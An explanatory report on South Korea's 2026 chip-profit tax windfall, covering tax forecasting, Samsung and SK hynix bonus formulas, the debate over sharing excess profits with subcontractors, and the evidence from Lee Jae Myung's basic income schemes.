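| 2022 | +52.5 |
| 2023 | −56.4 |
| 2024 | −30.8 |
| 2025 | −8.5 |

Corporate tax receipts fell short of forecast by 24.6 trillion won in 2023 and 15.2 trillion won in 2024, a little under half of the total tax shortfall in those two years. This was mainly because forecasters failed to predict how far profits would fall. The column also blames Yoon's tax cuts, which certainly lowered receipts, but forecasts normally allow for tax cuts already planned, so the cuts explain less of the gap between forecast and result.

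Excess tax revenue in 2021 and 2022 totaled 113.9 trillion won, and the shortfalls of the next three years totaled 95.7 trillion. If the government had saved all of the excess, it could have covered every shortfall and had about 18 trillion left, which is good evidence for a reserve. But a government that had promised in 2022 to pay a dividend every year would have had to borrow for it or break the promise from 2023. Kim's condition that only excess tax revenue should pay for the dividend would have prevented this, but people would have received no payment for three years.

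Tax receipts lag behind profits. In an earlier boom, Samsung and SK hynix made record profits in 2018 but paid their record tax, 15.6 trillion won, in 2019, after memory prices had dropped. A finance ministry can therefore collect its largest receipts just as the industry enters a slump.

### Whether the receipts will last

SK hynix expects the memory shortage to continue until 2030, because new factories take years to build and the technology keeps getting harder. Samsung expects demand to exceed supply through 2027. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but customers have backed these predictions with contracts. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The usual term is five years, and some customers are discussing longer ones. Samsung plans to commit 60% to 70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity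 to long-term contracts. Such contracts are a change from earlier booms, when customers could simply stop buying.

The contracts guarantee the quantity more firmly than the price, however. SK hynix's agreements let the price move with the market within a range. Suppose a company sells 100 units at 100 won each, and each unit costs 20 won to make, for a profit of 8,000 won. Contracts set a minimum price of 70 won for half of the units. If the market price drops to 50 won, the company earns 3,500 won on the contracted units and 2,500 won on the others. After costs of 2,000 won, its profit is 4,000 won, half of what it was. Without the contracts, its profit would have been 3,000 won, but even with them, tax receipts from the company would drop by about half.

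The long-term agreements also depend on the ability of the customers, who are AI companies or the cloud providers that serve them, to pay. BNK Securities kept a neutral rating on SK hynix in October while other brokers were raising their forecasts, because it expected memory demand to grow more slowly and saw a danger that high interest rates would weaken AI companies' credit (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 4분기 영업이익 100兆↑…줄지어 전망 상향*).

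Supply is also growing. SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, and will open its first factory at Yongin in 2027. Fortune's *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges* (2026) reported that the two companies announced plans in June to invest 800 trillion won in a new chip centre in the south-west of the country. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is adding capacity too, and expected its third-quarter sales to be about seven times those of a year earlier. High prices have set off the same kind of building that ended earlier booms, though this doesn't mean that a glut is near. The Bank of Korea has warned that reliance on chips could make an AI downturn more damaging for the whole economy.

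Investors became much more doubtful in the second half of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that they sold Samsung shares in July despite a record profit. By late November, a worldwide sell-off in AI shares had cut the Kospi to half its June peak. Profits were still rising, and several brokers expected SK hynix to earn more than 100 trillion won in the fourth quarter alone. A share price reflects profits expected many years ahead, so it can fall while profits rise if investors expect the good years to end sooner. The fall is a warning, but a budget office could not use it as a forecast, because share prices have been wrong about the memory-chip market before, in both directions.

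For the 2027 budget, the timing of a downturn matters most. The companies have already earned most of the profit on which they will pay tax in March 2027, so even a collapse in memory prices over the winter would hardly change that payment. The August payment is less secure. If the two companies earned half as much profit in the first half of 2027 as in the second half of 2026, they would pay about 37 trillion won less at a tax rate of 18%, or about 51 trillion less at 25%. Even the smaller reduction would exceed the tax shortfall of 2024.

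## Employee bonuses and the call to share with subcontractors

Chip profits reach the public slowly, through taxes and the government budget. Employees of SK hynix and Samsung could receive a share faster because their unions negotiated over bonuses tied to operating profit. When Kim Yong-beom wrote the May post, SK hynix already had such an agreement, and Samsung's largest union was threatening to strike for one.

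### SK hynix's formula

In September 2025 SK hynix and its unions agreed to put 10% of each year's operating profit into a bonus pool for ten years. They also abolished a cap that had limited each bonus to 1,000% of monthly base pay. The company pays 80% of a bonus early in the following year and 10% in each of the two years after that.

SK hynix's profit of 47.2 trillion won in 2025 produced a bonus pool of 4.72 trillion won, or about 139 million won for each of its roughly 34,000 employees. If the company makes the 266 trillion won that analysts forecast for 2026, the average bonus rises to about 782 million won. The example in the table is an employee who receives exactly the average.

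| Paid early in | From 2025 profit (million won) | From 2026 profit (million won) | Total (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 111 | | 111 |
| 2027 | 14 | 626 | 640 |
| 2028 | 14 | 78 | 92 |
| 2029 | | 78 | 78 |

Any profits from 2027 onwards would add to the figures in the last two rows. Without them, the employee's bonus would fall from 640 million won to 92 million in a single year. Under the formula, bonuses rise and fall with the memory chip market. This is hard on anyone who took out a mortgage in a good year, but the company only promises to share profits it has already earned.

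### The Samsung strike threat and the settlement

Samsung's largest union also demanded a fixed percentage of operating profit. Members rallied near the Pyeongtaek chip plant on 23 April. Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon mediated in person, and the two sides settled on 20 May, the day before a planned strike.

The agreement created a special bonus pool for the chip division equal to 10.5% of the division's operating profit, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DS 특별성과급 안내 9월로 연기…세부 지급 기준 검토*. The company will pay the bonus in its own shares. In June, Jung (2026) estimated in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* that each memory chip employee would likely receive up to 600 million won.

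A rough calculation gives a similar amount. If Samsung made about 59% of the 500 trillion won KB Securities forecast in April, and nearly all of it came from chips, the bonus pool would be about 31 trillion won. Split equally among roughly 78,000 chip employees, that is about 400 million won each. The 600 million estimate for memory staff could be higher because they get a larger share than other chip staff, or because it describes the best paid among them. With the later forecast of 385 trillion won for Samsung, the average would be about 510 million.

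These figures are still estimates. *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) said in July that some employees had already "received" as much as 600 million won, but Samsung had not yet set the detailed rules. At the end of August, Samsung postponed the rules to September because it still had to decide how to treat people who joined during the year, took leave or worked on fixed-term contracts.

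### Dividing the pool between profitable and loss-making units

Besides its memory business, the chip division has a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, and a unit called System LSI, which designs processors and image sensors. The foundry and System LSI have both lost money in recent years. The bonus pool is based on the whole division's profit, so their losses reduce it. If memory earns 110 and the other units lose 10, the pool is 10.5% of 100, not of 110.

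The union and the company then have to decide how much the loss-making units receive. For example, a division might have 60 people in memory, 40 in loss-making units and a bonus pool of 100.

| Rule | Each memory employee | Each employee in a loss-making unit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half to everyone, half to memory alone | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| All to memory | 1.67 | 0 |

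Sharing bonuses equally weakens the link between a unit's results and its pay. Giving them all to the memory division would punish foundry engineers for losses that may come from old investment decisions, and might drive away the people Samsung needs to turn the foundry business around.

Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances are outside this pool. Chip staff stood to get up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). At that ratio, if a chip worker gets 600 million won, a smartphone worker gets about 6 million. Roughly 18,000 workers left the union. Its membership fell from a peak of more than 76,000 to 58,270 on 4 June, less than half of the company's 128,881 employees, according to 김's *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기* (2026). Some opponents of the deal went to court in Suwon to have it cancelled,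 but Samsung was still preparing to carry it out in late August.

In August a union on the consumer side demanded the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*. At the 12 May closing price, that would be 279 million won each. Samsung defended the gap between the divisions by pointing to their different financial results.

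That defence is weaker than it looks, because each division's results depend partly on what the divisions charge each other. Suppose the phone division pays the chip division 30 for memory that used to cost 10. The chip division's profit rises by 20 and the phone division's falls by 20. Samsung's total profit is unchanged, yet the chip bonus pool grows by 2.1. Most of the chip division's profit comes from outside customers, so this cannot justify equal bonuses, but a small part of the division's gain does come at the expense of phone staff.

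### What payment in shares changes

Paying bonuses in shares gives employees a reason to care about the company's long-term value. Samsung does not have to pay cash when the bonuses are due, but it still needs to obtain the shares. TechNews' *薪資協議拍板，傳三星電子擬實施 90 兆韓圜庫藏股計畫* (2026), citing the news agency Yonhap, reported in June that Samsung, after agreeing to the bonuses, planned to buy back 90 trillion won of its own shares. That amount would cover more than two years of bonuses at the 2026 forecast.

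Employees also take on risk. If Samsung converted a bonus of 600 million won into shares at 279,000 won each, an employee would get about 2,150. If the share price halved before the employee could sell, the bonus would be worth 300 million won. The Kospi lost half its value between June and November, so the date on which Samsung sets the conversion price could matter as much as the 10.5%.

### Insiders, subcontractors and the young

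The payouts shifted attention from the chip companies' earnings to the divide between their direct employees and subcontracted workers. A cleaner at a Samsung plant may work for a subcontractor and get nothing from the bonus pool. A full-time worker on the 2027 minimum wage of 10,700 won an hour would earn about 26.8 million won a year and need more than 22 years to earn 600 million won. Kwon Soon-won, who heads the commission that sets the minimum wage, said that cleaning and facilities staff at partner companies had "also contributed to the performance" and that it would be good if small firms received a portion.

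In July, Samsung union leader Choi Seung-ho told members about a planned donation scheme and gave the public backlash as one of the reasons for it. Employees could choose to give 0.5% to 1% of their bonus, and Samsung might match it, according to *삼성전자 노사, DS 특별성과급 연계 사회공헌 프로그램 추진* (박, 2026). Someone with a bonus of 600 million won would give at most 6 million won, or 12 million with Samsung's match. Even if every chip employee gave the maximum and Samsung matched it, the scheme would raise only 2% of the bonus pool.

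Young people looking for a first job also have reason to feel left out, since they get nothing from a bonus for existing employees, but young people disagree on the remedy. Some in their twenties and thirties fear that making AI companies share their profits would reduce investment and therefore jobs for young people, while others want sharing because it could narrow the gap between rich and poor, according to 나 (2026), in *일자리 위축" vs "양극화 해소"…'AI 이익 공유' 청년도 분분*. Both groups appeal to fairness. A student who hopes to join SK hynix may see the bonus as a fair reward for winning a difficult competition, while a graduate on a temporary contract may see it as luck.

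### The labour minister's campaign

Kim Young-hoon, a minister and former leader of one of the two union federations, took up the subcontractors' case on 27 May, a week after the Samsung settlement. *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026) reports that he called semiconductors a "public good" and proposed talks on a South Korean form of "social solidarity wage". The People Power Party objected to the government interfering in how a private company divides its profit. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan wanted companies to reinvest the money. The presidential office said the subject deserved public debate.

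On 10 June the labour minister told the International Labour Organization, the UN labour agency, in Geneva that the benefits of AI should reach all countries and workers. The idea of solidarity wages comes from the Nordic countries. From the 1950s Swedish unions negotiated similar pay for similar work, regardless of the employer's profits. Workers at the most profitable companies earned less than those companies could have paid, and companies that could not afford the common wage had to become more efficient or close.

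Samsung's agreement ties pay to the profit of one division, which is the opposite of the Swedish model. Copying that model faithfully would therefore cut the bonuses of Samsung's own union members, and it would not by itself give the savings to subcontractors. In Sweden, wage restraint left the best companies with larger profits, and in the 1970s the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed moving part of those profits into worker-controlled funds.

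Lee Jong-sun, a director at the state-run Korea Labor and Employment Education Institute, said that large companies' excess profits also depend on the labour of subcontracted workers, so suppliers should have enough money to raise wages. Yang Kyung-soo, who leads the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wanted to use collective bargaining to decide how the profits are shared, and to include subcontracted workers. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told its members not to bargain over profit distribution.

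The minister, Kim Young-hoon, promised a green paper, a document that sets out questions for public discussion before the government chooses a policy. *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) cites an interview in which he said that the government would be "doomed to fail" if it decided the answers first and used dialogue only to reach them. Companies were still nervous. On 1 July a rumour spread that the government had written to Samsung and SK hynix to demand profit-sharing and cancel their wage agreements. Both companies and the government denied it.

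By then the ministry was becoming more cautious. It renamed its planned forum on solidarity wages and widened the agenda to the AI transition in general, which led to complaints that there would be no serious debate about bonuses, according to 이 (2026), in *경영계 “노동시장 유연화” vs 노동계 “초과이윤 재분배”… ‘N% 성과급’ 해법 모색*. In an opening speech at the forum on 14 July, the minister credited the boom to companies and their workers, the state's tax support and investment in power and water, subcontracted workers, and communities that had lived through disputes over new pylons. He also said fair distribution was itself a more certain form of reinvestment.

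After the forum, a ministry spokeswoman told Jung that the ministry had set no criteria for what counts as excess gains, how much of them companies should share, or how. That was consistent with the promise of an open discussion, but the minister had been arguing for seven weeks that companies should share some of these gains, and neither supporters nor opponents could work out what that would cost.

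### Excess over what?

Everyone at the forum had difficulty defining "excess gains". Jung Heung-jun, a labour expert at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, said that officials used the term to mean profits far above a company's own past performance, and that the country had not decided whether to measure them by operating or net profit. The choice makes a large difference, since SK hynix's net income in the third quarter of 2026 was less than half its operating profit.

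The baseline also matters, although less in 2026 than in later years. SK hynix's operating profit averaged about 16 trillion won a year from 2021 to 2025, including a loss in 2023. The next table uses the forecast of 266 trillion won for 2026 and assumes the same profit for 2027.

| Normal profit is | Excess in 2026 (trillion won) | Excess in 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| The previous year's profit | 219 | 0 |
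| The average of the previous five years | 250 | 199 |
| The fixed average of 2021 to 2025 | 250 | 250 |

The first rule would give suppliers a share once and then nothing, even though the company would still be just as rich. Under the last rule, the company might still be sharing "excess" profit in 2035, after spending hundreds of trillions of won on factories that ought to earn a return.

In 2011, former prime minister Chung Un-chan proposed that large South Korean companies share profits above their annual targets with suppliers. A company could have avoided paying by setting a high target. Business groups and parts of the government resisted the plan, and it ended as a set of voluntary agreements with government incentives, Jo writes.

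Even with an agreed sum, someone would have to decide how to divide it. An unnamed chip-industry official asked Jung whether the companies that sold it furniture and office supplies had contributed to the profits, and how anyone could calculate each supplier's percentage. Contribution is also an awkward standard for the minister's purpose. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, surely contributed more to the boom than the contractor who cleans the floors, but nobody in Seoul wants to share the profits with ASML. The case for the cleaners is stronger if it rests on their low pay and weak bargaining power, but that argument applies equally to hospital cleaners.

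### Industry's case

The companies mainly argue that they need the money for investment. At the end of June, Samsung Group and SK Group pledged a combined 4,755 trillion won (about $3.05 trillion at the time) for chips and AI infrastructure, in support of the government's plan to develop regions outside Seoul. That is more than seven times the operating profit analysts expect Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to make in 2026. An industry official told Nam that calls to share excess profits could weaken companies' incentive to invest and their ability to compete abroad.

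A pledge so far beyond current earnings must be spread over many years, and the groups can slow it down if memory prices fall. It is better evidence of their investment plans than that they can't afford to share profits with suppliers. The bonuses also weaken the argument that the companies need the money for factories. At the forecast profits, the two agreements would give employees about 67 trillion won for 2026, roughly a tenth of operating profit. Giving suppliers 1% of operating profit would cost 6.5 trillion. If 67 trillion does not endanger the factories, it is hard to see how 6.5 trillion would. The companies could answer that they need the bonuses to keep engineers from leaving for competitors.

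The writer and broadcaster Heo Ji-woong objected on Instagram that people who wanted to share the profits had never offered to share failures and losses, and warned that Chinese competitors would overtake the South Korean companies. Suppliers do bear some of the losses, because they lose orders when chip makers cut production, but they do not repay past bonuses, and shareholders bear most of the loss. Other critics noted that oil refiners had also made huge profits in past commodity booms without anyone calling oil a public good.

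One proposal, reported in 이데일리's *초과이윤 분배에 '333기금' 제안…상생·투자기금 법제화해야* (2026), would create a "333 fund" by law and spend large companies' excess profits on subcontracted workers, national development and help for contributing companies in trouble. Helping those companies makes the fund fairer to shareholders than a levy that takes profits in good years and gives no help in bad ones. But the fund would be poor insurance if both chip companies needed help at once, as they would have in 2023.

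### Skills and incentives instead of a share

At the forum, Yoon Dong-yeol, a business professor at Konkuk University, called for "social solidarity investment" in people, skills and suppliers to create future gains to share. He wanted to drop the question of how to divide this year's surplus. Other speakers suggested using additional tax revenue for funds that would support AI training and a stronger safety net. This approach doesn't require a definition of excess profit, and it might help young people who have no employer to bargain with. However, a training fund is a poor substitute for higher pay for a 58-year-old subcontracted cleaner.

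Ahn Jong-ki of Korea University's labour research institute preferred incentives, under which a company that raised its subcontractors' pay could get an advantage in public procurement, regulation or tax. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, had pointed out that under current law a third party cannot dictate what a company pays its workers. Incentives avoid this problem because the company would decide for itself whether the advantage was worth the cost. But Samsung and SK hynix sell most of their chips abroad and would gain little from a preference in South Korean procurement. A tax incentive would have more effect, but it would reduce the revenue meant to fund the people's dividend.

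### The September guidelines and the missing green paper

The ministry's next firm step concerned employees rather than subcontractors. On 3 September it published guidelines for the "Yellow Envelope" law, which had widened the right to bargain and strike and allowed some subcontracted workers to negotiate with the main company. Under the guidelines, employers generally do not have to bargain over bonuses linked to company profit, because tax, dividends and investment also come out of profit.

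Five days later Kim Young-hoon said on the radio that it was wrong to take bonuses out of operating profit before tax, like a lender who deducts interest in advance. When asked, he agreed that a strike for a bonus like Samsung's would be illegal under the new guidelines, according to 박 (2026), in *김영훈 "삼성전자 '영업익 N% 성과급' 요구, 쟁의 땐 불법*. The guidelines do not apply to existing agreements. In May, Kim, as minister, had helped negotiate a bonus of 10.5% of operating profit for Samsung's employees, who were threatening to strike. They keep that bonus, but workers elsewhere can no longer legally strike for one like it. If the guidelines also apply to subcontracted workers, they block much of what Yang had hoped to win through bargaining.

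The ministry does not appear to have published the green paper by early December. In August it was still promising a "new social contract" for the AI era, according to *노동부, 이달 중 '영업이익 N% 성과급' 지침 발표* (권, 2026). In November a task force under the finance minister took over part of the subject, with working groups on gaps in the labour market and between industries, regions, generations and social classes. Each group was due to report its goals by early December, in time for the 2027 economic growth plan, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to launch task force to tackle disparities* (2026). On 1 December, Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon met about 50 platform workers, freelancers and others to discuss gaps in their welfare protection, 이데일리 reported.

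## Lee Jae Myung's basic income programmes

Lee Jae Myung had been giving people small, equal payments for ten years before Kim Yong-beom proposed a people's dividend. He began as mayor of Seongnam, a city just south-east of Seoul, and continued as governor of Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, and later as president. Most of the money came as vouchers or local currency, which recipients could spend only at certain shops in their own area.

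| Scheme | Payment per person | Who qualifies | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seongnam youth dividend, from 2016 | 1 million won a year planned, half paid at first | 24-year-olds with three years' residence | City budget |
| Gyeonggi youth basic income, from 2019 | 1 million won over one year | 24-year-olds with long residence | Province and cities |
| 2022 campaign pledge, never enacted | 1 million won a year, and 2 million for people aged 19 to 29 | Everyone | Budget savings, then land and carbon taxes |
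| Consumption coupons, 2025 | 150,000 to 550,000 won in two rounds | Everyone, then about 90% of people | Supplementary budget, largely borrowed |
| Rural basic income, from 2026 | 150,000 won a month | Residents of selected counties | National, provincial and county budgets |

### The youth schemes in Seongnam and Gyeonggi

About 11,000 young people in Seongnam qualified for the youth dividend when it began in January 2016. The conservative national government had not approved the scheme and could cut the city's grants in response, so Lee paid half the planned amount and held the rest back. Some recipients soon offered their paper vouchers for sale online at a discount. If a recipient sold a 125,000-won voucher for 100,000 won, Seongnam's shops would still receive the full amount when the buyer spent it, but the recipient would lose 25,000 won because of the restriction on where the voucher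 could be used.

As governor, Lee extended the idea to all of Gyeonggi in April 2019, offering 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter for four quarters, according to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). Applicants must have lived in the province for three consecutive years or ten years in total. Their income, assets and job do not affect eligibility. They can spend the money at traditional markets and small shops but not at department stores or large supermarkets, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do to Give 1 Million Won Basic Income to 24-Year-Old Youths*. Roughly 175,000 people were eligible in the first year, for a cost of up to 175 billion won. The province paid about 70% of it, and the cities and counties paid the rest.

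Gyeonggi's Youth Basic Income still exists, but Seongnam, by then under a conservative mayor, and Uijeongbu declined to run it in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *A 24-Year-Old Youth Living in Seongnam and Uijeongbu Will Not Receive*. Kim Dong-yeon, Lee's successor as governor and a member of the same party, objected to the name. He said that a basic income has to be unconditional, universal and regular, and that a temporary payment to 24-year-olds is not one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-yeon "I will prepare improvement measures for Youth Basic Income"*. Some recipients interviewed by researchers also questioned the words "youth" and "basic" and said the amount fell short of what they would call basic, according to BIEN's *Amanda final project summary of report on Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income* (2021).

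### What the Gyeonggi evaluation measured

The Gyeonggi Research Institute, the province's own think tank, published the largest study of the scheme in December 2020. It surveyed 11,335 recipients before and after they received the money, according to K-Popped (2021), a blog about South Korea. The institute used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among recipients with the change among similar people who got nothing. For example, if recipients' average happiness score rose from 6.0 to 6.5 while that of other 24-year-olds rose from 6.0 to 6.2, the estimated effect would be 0.3, because 0.2 of the rise would presumably have happened anyway.

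Basic Income Today's *Results from the Youth Basic Income in South Korea* reports that the study found improvements in happiness, mental health, diet, exercise, economic activity and "dream capital", a measure of hope and confidence about the future. Researchers also spoke to 42 recipients individually or in focus groups.

The sample is large, but most of these outcomes are self-reported, and people who have just received money from the province may give its researchers more positive answers. A study that tests so many outcomes will also find some improvements by chance. It provides little evidence about whether a permanent basic income would make people work less, because hardly anyone would leave a job for a million won a year, or about 83,000 won a month.

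A later report on local businesses found that small firms' sales rose by 45%, according to BIEN. That figure must describe a much narrower group of shops than small firms in general, or include growth that the scheme did not cause. If the whole 175 billion won had been new spending and had raised sales by 45%, the firms' earlier sales would have been only about 390 billion won a year, or 30,000 won for each of Gyeonggi's 13 million residents.

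In 2020 Lee called the results of Finland's basic income experiment very meaningful because the payments had reduced the shock of unemployment and improved people's lives (Lim, *Lee Jae-myung "Basic Income Improves Quality of Life"*). Finland paid 2,000 randomly selected unemployed people 560 euros a month for two years. Recipients worked about six more days a year than the control group and reported better well-being. Random selection makes this comparison much stronger than Gyeonggi's. But the Finns received roughly nine times as much a month as Gyeonggi's recipients and had all been unemployed at the start, so the result does not carry over easily to a payment for every 24-year-old.

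### The 2022 pledge and its taxes

In July 2021, while seeking the Democratic Party's presidential nomination, Lee promised a national basic income. It would begin with a single payment of 250,000 won in 2023 and rise to 1 million won a year by the end of his term, with another million a year for people aged 19 to 29. The full scheme would have cost around 59 trillion won a year for about 52 million people, including 7 million in that age group. Lee's long-term goal was 500,000 won a month.

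Lee Nak-yeon, a former prime minister and Lee Jae Myung's main rival for the nomination, attacked the long-term goal. He said it would cost 300 trillion won a year, more than half of the national budget, and was "fiction" without a funding plan, according to Oh, in *Lee Nak-yeon Throws a Check at Lee Jae-myung*. The arithmetic is right, but Lee Jae Myung did have a plan for the smaller sum. He wanted to find the first 50 trillion won by cutting other spending and tax breaks, and then to introduce two taxes.

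The first was a tax on land. Lee estimated that a rate of 1% would raise about 50 trillion won a year and leave most households better off, because land ownership is highly concentrated. A family of three with land worth 200 million won would pay 2 million won and receive 3 million. It would break even at 300 million won and lose money above that. But some owners of valuable land, such as pensioners in Seoul, have little cash to pay the tax.

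The second was a carbon tax of 50,000 won per tonne of carbon dioxide, which Lee expected to raise about 30 trillion won. A carbon tax is supposed to make companies emit less, so its revenue falls if it works, and a basic income that depends on it needs either a rising tax rate or another source of funding. Kim's dividend has a similar flaw because it relies on excess tax revenue, which shrinks as forecasts improve.

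By late November 2021 Lee was saying he would not introduce the land tax if the public opposed it. He lost the election to Yoon Suk Yeol in March 2022 by less than one percentage point.

### From basic income to an "AI basic society"

In the 2025 campaign, Lee spoke less of basic income and more of a "basic society", in which the community guarantees everyone essentials such as housing, health care and some income. This idea commits a government to much less than the 2022 pledge, since it specifies no sum to be paid to everyone and can be pursued through many separate programmes. Lee announced his basic society pledges on 22 May 2025, and some of them still resembled a basic income, according to Financial News.

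AI came into the idea as a way to pay for it. Lee said that guaranteeing people's lives takes financial capacity and that he believed "AI will open that path", according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*. This is the reasoning behind the slogan "AI basic society", in which the gains from AI would pay for the guarantees.

In March 2025 Lee suggested that the public could get its share of those gains by owning stakes in companies. If South Korea produced a company like Nvidia and the public owned 30% of it, he said, the country would not need to rely on taxes. Critics called this anti-business and suspected that the state would interfere in companies it part-owned. Later that month Lee complained to the historian Yuval Harari that people had branded him a communist for the idea. He argued that AI needs so much investment that only big companies and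 a few people may profit, so the public sector should invest and share the returns, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Met Yuval Harari*.

The remark about taxes was an exaggeration. Even if the public owned 30% of Samsung and SK hynix, and both companies paid out all of their forecast operating profit for 2026, the public would receive about 195 trillion won, well under half of what the government expects to collect in tax. But the charge of communism is also wrong. Unlike a government that imposes a windfall tax, a state that buys 30% of a new company provides 30% of the money and loses it if the company fails.

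### The 2025 consumption coupons

Lee intended his first large payment as president to revive weak consumer spending. From July 2025 the government gave everyone coupons worth at least 150,000 won. People just above the poverty line got 300,000 and the poorest got 400,000. People outside the capital region got an extra 30,000, or 50,000 in areas that were losing population. A second round in September gave another 100,000 won to everyone except roughly the richest tenth. The two rounds cost about 13.5 trillion won. People had to spend the coupons by the end of November, mostly at small businesses.

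The coupons were a one-off and paid poorer people more, so they were not a basic income. They still help in judging Lee's schemes, which all depend on the claim that vouchers create new spending. A family that already spends 400,000 won a month at local shops can use a 150,000-won coupon for part of that and save the cash. The shops then earn no more than before, though the government can report that people used the whole coupon.

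To measure new spending, researchers have to compare sales with what they would have been without the payments. KDI researchers did this for the first nationwide relief payment, which the previous Democratic Party government made in May 2020. They found that card sales at eligible businesses rose by about 26% to 36% of the money paid out. At those rates, the 2025 coupons would have created 3.5 to 4.9 trillion won of new spending, but the rates could well differ because shoppers in 2020 were also avoiding infection. Private consumption grew by about 1.3% in the third quarter of 2025, a good result by recent standards, but share prices were rising and a long political crisis had just ended, so the coupons cannot explain all of the growth.

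Households save the remaining money or use it to repay debts, which benefits them but does little for shopkeepers. Helping shopkeepers was the main argument for using coupons instead of cash.

### The rural trial in Yeoncheon

Lee planned one controlled experiment as governor. The province would choose a rural area, pay between 3,000 and 7,000 residents a monthly sum for at least two years and compare them with residents of a similar area, according to Cities Today. Researchers would study well-being, work, inequality and the local economy. The province chose Cheongsan, a township of about 3,900 people in Yeoncheon County, near the border with North Korea. Payments of 150,000 won a month began in 2022, after Lee had left office.

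Cheongsan's population rose to about 4,200 in the first year, then fell by more than a hundred over the next two. People evidently will move for 150,000 won a month, but the payment did not lead to lasting growth. However, the trial covered only one township, where a single factory or army housing block could produce a change of this size. The trial probably did more to show that a rural office could check residents' addresses and load their cards every month than to establish the effects of a basic income.

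### The national pilot of 2026

The national government adopted the same sum for a pilot running through 2026 and 2027. Payments began in ten counties in late February 2026, and seven more joined in August. By the end of October, the 17 counties had paid out 516.8 billion won, and about 493,000 people had applied, according to Financial News' *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026). Edaily's *농어촌 기본소득 17→36개 군…담양·양구 등 19곳 추가* (2026) reports that the pilot will expand to 36 counties in January 2027.

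All residents of a participating county can apply, regardless of age, income or occupation, and a family of four receives 600,000 won a month. In the original design, the national government pays 40% of the cost, and the province and the county pay 30% each. Counties may add their own money, and iNews24 reports that Yeongdong plans an extra 10,000 won a month and Goesan an extra 50,000. Goesan joined because it was losing taxpayers, so it would be a heavy burden for the county to pay 95,000 of each 200,000 won, as it would have to under the original split.

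Recipients get the money on a card that works only at registered local businesses. The money expires after about three months for people in the main towns and six months for those in the villages, where there are fewer shops. Spending at some types of business is limited to 60,000 won a month, and residents of Boeun have complained about this limit and the lack of places to spend the money, according to *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파* (소, 2026).

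Officials also have to exclude people who register an address in the county without living there. A resident has to live in the county at least three days a week, so someone who works in Seoul can still qualify, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul Office Workers Also Eligible for Basic Income*. Newcomers may wait 90 days while officials visit the address, look at utility bills or ask the neighbours. Anyone who cheats has to repay the money and may be barred for two years. The residency checks drew privacy complaints before the first payment went out.

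### What the rural figures show

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of the first ten counties | 319,005 (September 2025) | 334,150 (May 2026) | +4.7% |
| Businesses accepting the vouchers there | 14,253 | 16,180 | +13.5% |
| Vouchers spent in Okcheon, January to November | 108.1 billion won | 167.6 billion won | +55% |
| Sales at nine restaurants in Okcheon, January to November | 433 million won | 785 million won | +81% |

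The first two rows come from the agriculture ministry, as Herald Business reported in June, and the last two from Okcheon County.

The restaurant figures are the weakest. The county picked one restaurant in each of its nine townships and had no comparison group. It counted every kind of voucher, including farmers' allowances and fuel relief, and it appears to have counted only sales that customers paid for with vouchers. If so, a regular who switched from a credit card to a voucher would have raised the total without eating there more often. The county's own basic income official told iNews24 that nine restaurants were too few to generalise from.

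The number of participating businesses is also a poor measure of growth, because it includes existing shops that sign up as well as new ones. In four counties of North Jeolla Province, 469 businesses had joined by the end of June, but only 67 were newly opened, iNews24 reported. The new businesses still matter, because 26 of them opened in villages where residents had few places to eat or buy food. In village shops that take the vouchers, basic income accounted for 41% of payments.

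Population growth is the most convincing result. The ten counties had been shrinking for years and then gained about 15,000 people in eight months, and the number of residents aged 19 to 34 rose by 9.0%. Population and card sales also grew faster than in depopulating counties that had no basic income, according to Financial News. Much of the growth came before the payments began. Asia Business Daily's *Households of Four to Receive 600,000 Won Monthly* reports that Cheongyang's population was already rising in November 2025, after seven years of decline. In Boeun, 1,079 people moved in during the seven weeks after the government selected the county, before it had paid anyone. It is hard to explain so many arrivals in seven weeks except by the coming payments.

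A county can gain people while the countryside as a whole does not. Suppose two counties have 10,000 residents each, and 300 people move from one to the other to receive the payment. One county shrinks by 3% while the other grows by 3%, so a study comparing them would find an effect of six percentage points, even though their combined population hasn't changed. Something similar is happening in North Jeolla. Of the 7,363 people who moved to its four pilot counties, 2,994 came from elsewhere in the same province, according to 김 (2026), in *고창·임실군, 내년부터 군민 1인당 15만원 기본소득 받는다*. After departures and deaths, the four counties had grown by 2,666 people.

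Such moves will probably add less as the pilot spreads, because there will be fewer counties outside it for people to leave. That will also make it harder to compare pilot counties with the rest. Of 69 depopulating rural counties, 59 were outside the pilot when it began, and only 33 will still be outside it in 2027. For 2026, researchers could make a better comparison using the 44 counties that applied for the second round, setting the seven that were accepted against the 37 that were not. This would remove some of the difference between counties that wanted the scheme and those that did not, but it would not account for differences in the quality of their applications.

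On work there is little to go on, because the ministry's main measures for the first year are population, spending and new businesses.

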